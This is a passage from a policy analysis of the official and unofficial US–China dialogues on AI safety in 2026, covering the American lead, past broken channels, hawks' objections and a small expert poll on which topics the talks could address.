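Bessent defended the talks in May by saying they would not be happening if China were ahead. His descriptions of the American lead have varied. In April he put it at three to six months, according to the Miami Herald, but in May he called the United States the "undisputed leader" and China "substantially behind". A lead of three to six months may be decisive in competing for customers, but it also means that Chinese developers, and anyone who downloads their models, will soon have abilities that worry Americans today.

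Bessent's remark makes some sense, because the country with better models can describe dangers the other hasn't yet encountered, and its testing methods are likely to become the standard. It can also walk out without losing much. But if Washington refused to talk whenever China was ahead, it would end the dialogue when it most needed warnings about Chinese systems. Bessent might answer that Beijing would then have no reason to give those warnings.

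Trump starts from the same American lead but is much less keen on guardrails. Lawder and Freifeld reported that in September he agreed to the alert channel but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Exchanging warnings and testing methods requires no regulation, so the president and his Treasury secretary can both support the dialogue as it stands, though they might disagree if it began to produce limits.

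The American lead may also make Beijing less willing to bargain. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September that China seems to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating controls from "behind". Kimmel expects China to treat AI the same way and to suspect that any proposed deal is a covert attempt to contain it. McGuire, by contrast, believes a wider American lead would eventually make China want limits. The nuclear comparison supports Kimmel's view, since the United States has had the larger arsenal for decades without persuading China to negotiate. But China may value limits on AI more if it comes to fear American systems, as McGuire expects.

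### Official channels that broke down

China has suspended official dialogues with the United States over unrelated disputes. After Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, it halted talks on law enforcement and climate change and talks between the two militaries. Kimmel also cites major pullbacks after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese jet in 2001.

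The AI dialogue could go the same way. Geopolitechs writes that China approached the 2024 talks much as it approaches climate, as a technical discussion that also helps steady the wider relationship. If Beijing uses talks to show goodwill, it can also suspend them to show anger. In Shenzhen, Xi followed his remarks on AI by warning that the United States must handle Taiwan properly to avoid a serious shock to relations. Two months earlier, the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank in Washington, reported that a White House review was holding up a sale of more than $14 billion in weapons to Taiwan. If Trump approved the sale, Beijing might cancel the next AI session. Some hawks would worry more that Trump might delay the sale to protect the talks.

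Kimmel's example of a failed hotline is especially relevant to the alert channel. In 2023, during the dispute over a Chinese surveillance balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his Chinese counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, which the two countries had set up for crises. The Chinese military did not connect the call. A government that doesn't want to discuss a crisis can leave the phone unanswered. A written alert would deliver its warning even if nobody in Beijing wanted to talk, but Beijing could still decline to send back an explanation or an assurance.

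The 2015 cybersecurity agreement failed for a different reason. During Xi's state visit that year, both countries promised not to conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies. Neither trusted the other to judge intent, so each could deny breaking the promise. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable. Officials will face a similar problem if they have to decide whether a human was "involved" in a military decision that AI shaped.

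These failures weaken the assumption that a government's mandate makes its promises reliable. Two presidents with full authority made the 2015 agreement, and the defence line was an official channel that Chinese officials chose not to use. Unofficial dialogues can't produce binding promises, but nobody relies on them for that. A broken official promise can do more damage because governments may base plans on it.

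### Hawks who oppose the official talks

Some hawks distrust the official dialogue too. Senator Blumenthal said in May that he expected China to use it to steal intellectual property. Kimmel describes, without naming its members, a "vocal camp" that believes China has little reason to concede anything in direct talks. This camp thinks Beijing benefits from long negotiations because they delay any change to the status quo. Both governments may also want talks regardless of the results, to give their leaders something to announce or to look responsible.

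The evidence from 2026 partly supports this. China announced a dialogue in May, both governments announced a dialogue and a channel in September, and Bessent reported an understanding on military AI in November, with few published details of any of them. But the talks did not stop Washington from tightening export controls. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department took new steps against Chinese companies that rent computing power from overseas data centres. After the meeting, Bessent said that China could still buy nothing more advanced than Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, and credited Trump with taking a "very firm line".

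Hawks who fear a bargain over chips have better reason to worry about who is negotiating. Kimmel argues that export controls belong in economic talks, where officials already discuss them, and that the AI dialogue should exclude them. But the September talks on AI were part of an economic negotiation in which Bessent and He also discussed tariffs. Bessent had spoken publicly of differences between his department and the Commerce Department over chip restrictions, though he played them down after Shenzhen. Nothing published shows that anyone linked AI safety to chips in New York. However, officials who handle both can offer a concession on one in return for progress on the other, as some hawks fear. The talks could also become another argument about chips, as they did in Geneva.

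Another objection is that the two governments could agree on the same wording but disagree about what it requires of them. In a July speech to the World AI Conference, Xi said that AI should be "secure and controllable." An American might take that to mean safe for its users, but Kimmel warns that Chinese officials may also mean protecting China's own technology from foreign threats. The Brookings–Tsinghua glossary could help officials spot such differences.

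Kimmel considers the hawks' complaints fair but does not think they rule out useful cooperation. The two countries will never agree on censorship, for example, so Kimmel would have Washington develop countermeasures at home. But both governments want to keep terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons. This will not reassure a hawk who thinks Beijing would rather gain technology than reduce that danger. Washington can still learn something by proposing a narrow exchange, because a Chinese refusal to discuss even terrorism would support the hawks' view.

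### Kimmel's poll

Kimmel's small poll suggests that people who have negotiated with China have less faith in official talks than people who take part in unofficial ones. Kimmel asked two groups about twelve possible topics for a government dialogue on AI safety. The first group was seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and the second was six people who worked on AI safety or took part in unofficial (Track 2) dialogues about it.

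Each person rated every topic from 1 to 5 for both feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that a government dialogue would make meaningful progress on the topic, given the many ways such talks fail. Value meant how much the topic mattered for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation on the topics was valuable. But the former officials rated only two of the twelve above 50 percent for feasibility. One was nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already reached an agreement. The other was using new AI models to find and fix security flaws in open-source software. The Track 2 and AI safety group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and also considered them more urgent.

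Four topics did best when Kimmel combined feasibility and value:

- the danger that AI will help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on AI models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

Kimmel recommends starting with a working group on one or two narrow subjects. The group would first exchange information that is easy to share, then move on to closer technical and political cooperation if that went well.

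The results can't show what China specialists or AI safety experts think in general, because only thirteen people took part. Kimmel found the former officials through professional contacts and the others through contacts and referrals, so people with similar opinions may have recommended one another. In a group of seven, one person changing a rating by two points on the five-point scale would move the average by nearly 0.3, enough to push a borderline topic past the midpoint. Kimmel also did not poll anyone on the Chinese side, although feasibility depends on both sides' willingness to cooperate.

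The choice of topics may also have affected the result. Kimmel took some from a paper by Siddiqui and colleagues on promising subjects for US–China dialogues and others from press coverage of the official talks. One might expect a list drawn partly from promising subjects to produce hopeful answers, which makes the former officials' pessimism more striking.

The gap between the groups may exist because the former officials, who have watched so many agreements fail, have a better sense of what China will agree to. Or they may be judging AI by disputes over trade and hacking, while the other group better understands where the two countries' interests overlap. The gap may also reflect who takes part, since people who expect dialogue to fail are unlikely to spend years in Track 2. The poll can't distinguish between these explanations, and it included no question about whether unofficial dialogue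 works or is safe.

Even so, its main topics would be awkward for anyone worried about leaks. Officials who discuss how AI might help someone build a biological weapon need advisers who understand how that could happen, and the details are dangerous. Using AI to find flaws in open-source software raises the same difficulty as the Chinese request for Mythos in Singapore, because the model could also help an attacker. Kimmel notes that a statement of principles might help with open-source software but that the work would require close cooperation. These risks come from the topics themselves, so they would also arise in talks between officials.

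### Expertise outside government

Officials cannot prepare for these talks using only what their governments know, because much of the expertise is in the leading AI companies, universities, think tanks and AI safety organisations. Kimmel writes that both governments are still working out their positions and recruiting people who can deal with those companies. The alert channel especially depends on companies, since a government can't report an incident that a company has not told it about.

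But outside experts can advise the government without meeting Chinese ones. Kimmel first recommends a public request for comments, like the one Washington issued for the Board of Trade after the May summit. Washington would ask which safety efforts will suffer without the other government's help, what early signs of danger the newest downloadable models show, and which good practices companies would like both governments to endorse. American companies and researchers could answer all three questions without speaking to anyone in Beijing, so a hawk could support the request and still oppose scientist-led dialogue.

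Without unofficial dialogues, American experts could tell Washington less about how Chinese developers think. Kimmel cites Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, which counted twelve such dialogues between China and the West. In the two years after Geneva, when the governments held no formal AI talks, these meetings revealed serious risks. Kimmel wants officials to say what they need to know, get closer to "the margins" of these dialogues and keep the decisions for themselves. This resembles the Thailand group's arrangement with the Pentagon.

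Chinese commentators on the official talks also draw on unofficial contacts. The Yuyuan Tantian commentary draws on people at the centre of the Track 2 dialogues, a former OpenAI engineer and the person involved in the Chinese negotiations. Another source was Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thought that Washington might move slowly and that California could go first, building trust and an institutional framework that others could adopt. A hawk who worries about whether participants have a mandate should probably find this more troubling than a meeting of professors, because McNerney can help make law in the state where many of the leading AI companies are based but has no authority to conduct American foreign policy.

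In Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent, the American official in charge, had already put a similar topic, testing before release, on his list. Abiri's proposal would go further if it led to requirements, which Trump has resisted.

### Bessent at the National Committee

Bessent chose to give his most detailed speech on the official dialogue to the National Committee, which lists Track 2 dialogues among its main programmes and published joint recommendations from them in October 2025. He told guests at the committee's gala dinner that the United States would work to bring the two peoples closer. After the dinner, Sarah Beran, the former diplomat who had described using Track 2 to revive military talks, became the committee's president, according to Shi and Liu's *U.S. officials, experts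 urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (2026).

Bessent's speech at the gala makes it harder to treat his April attack on Sanders's panel as opposition to all unofficial contact. Someone who considered all such dialogue harmful would have been an odd choice of speaker, and might have turned the invitation down. Bessent may object to foreign scientists advising Congress in public, but not to business leaders and former diplomats meeting their Chinese counterparts in private. However, speaking at the gala does not mean he endorses everything the host does, and he does not seem to have mentioned Track 2.

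Beran, Kyle Chan and Henrietta Levin discussed the Shenzhen summit's results on AI safety and trade in NCUSCR's video *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
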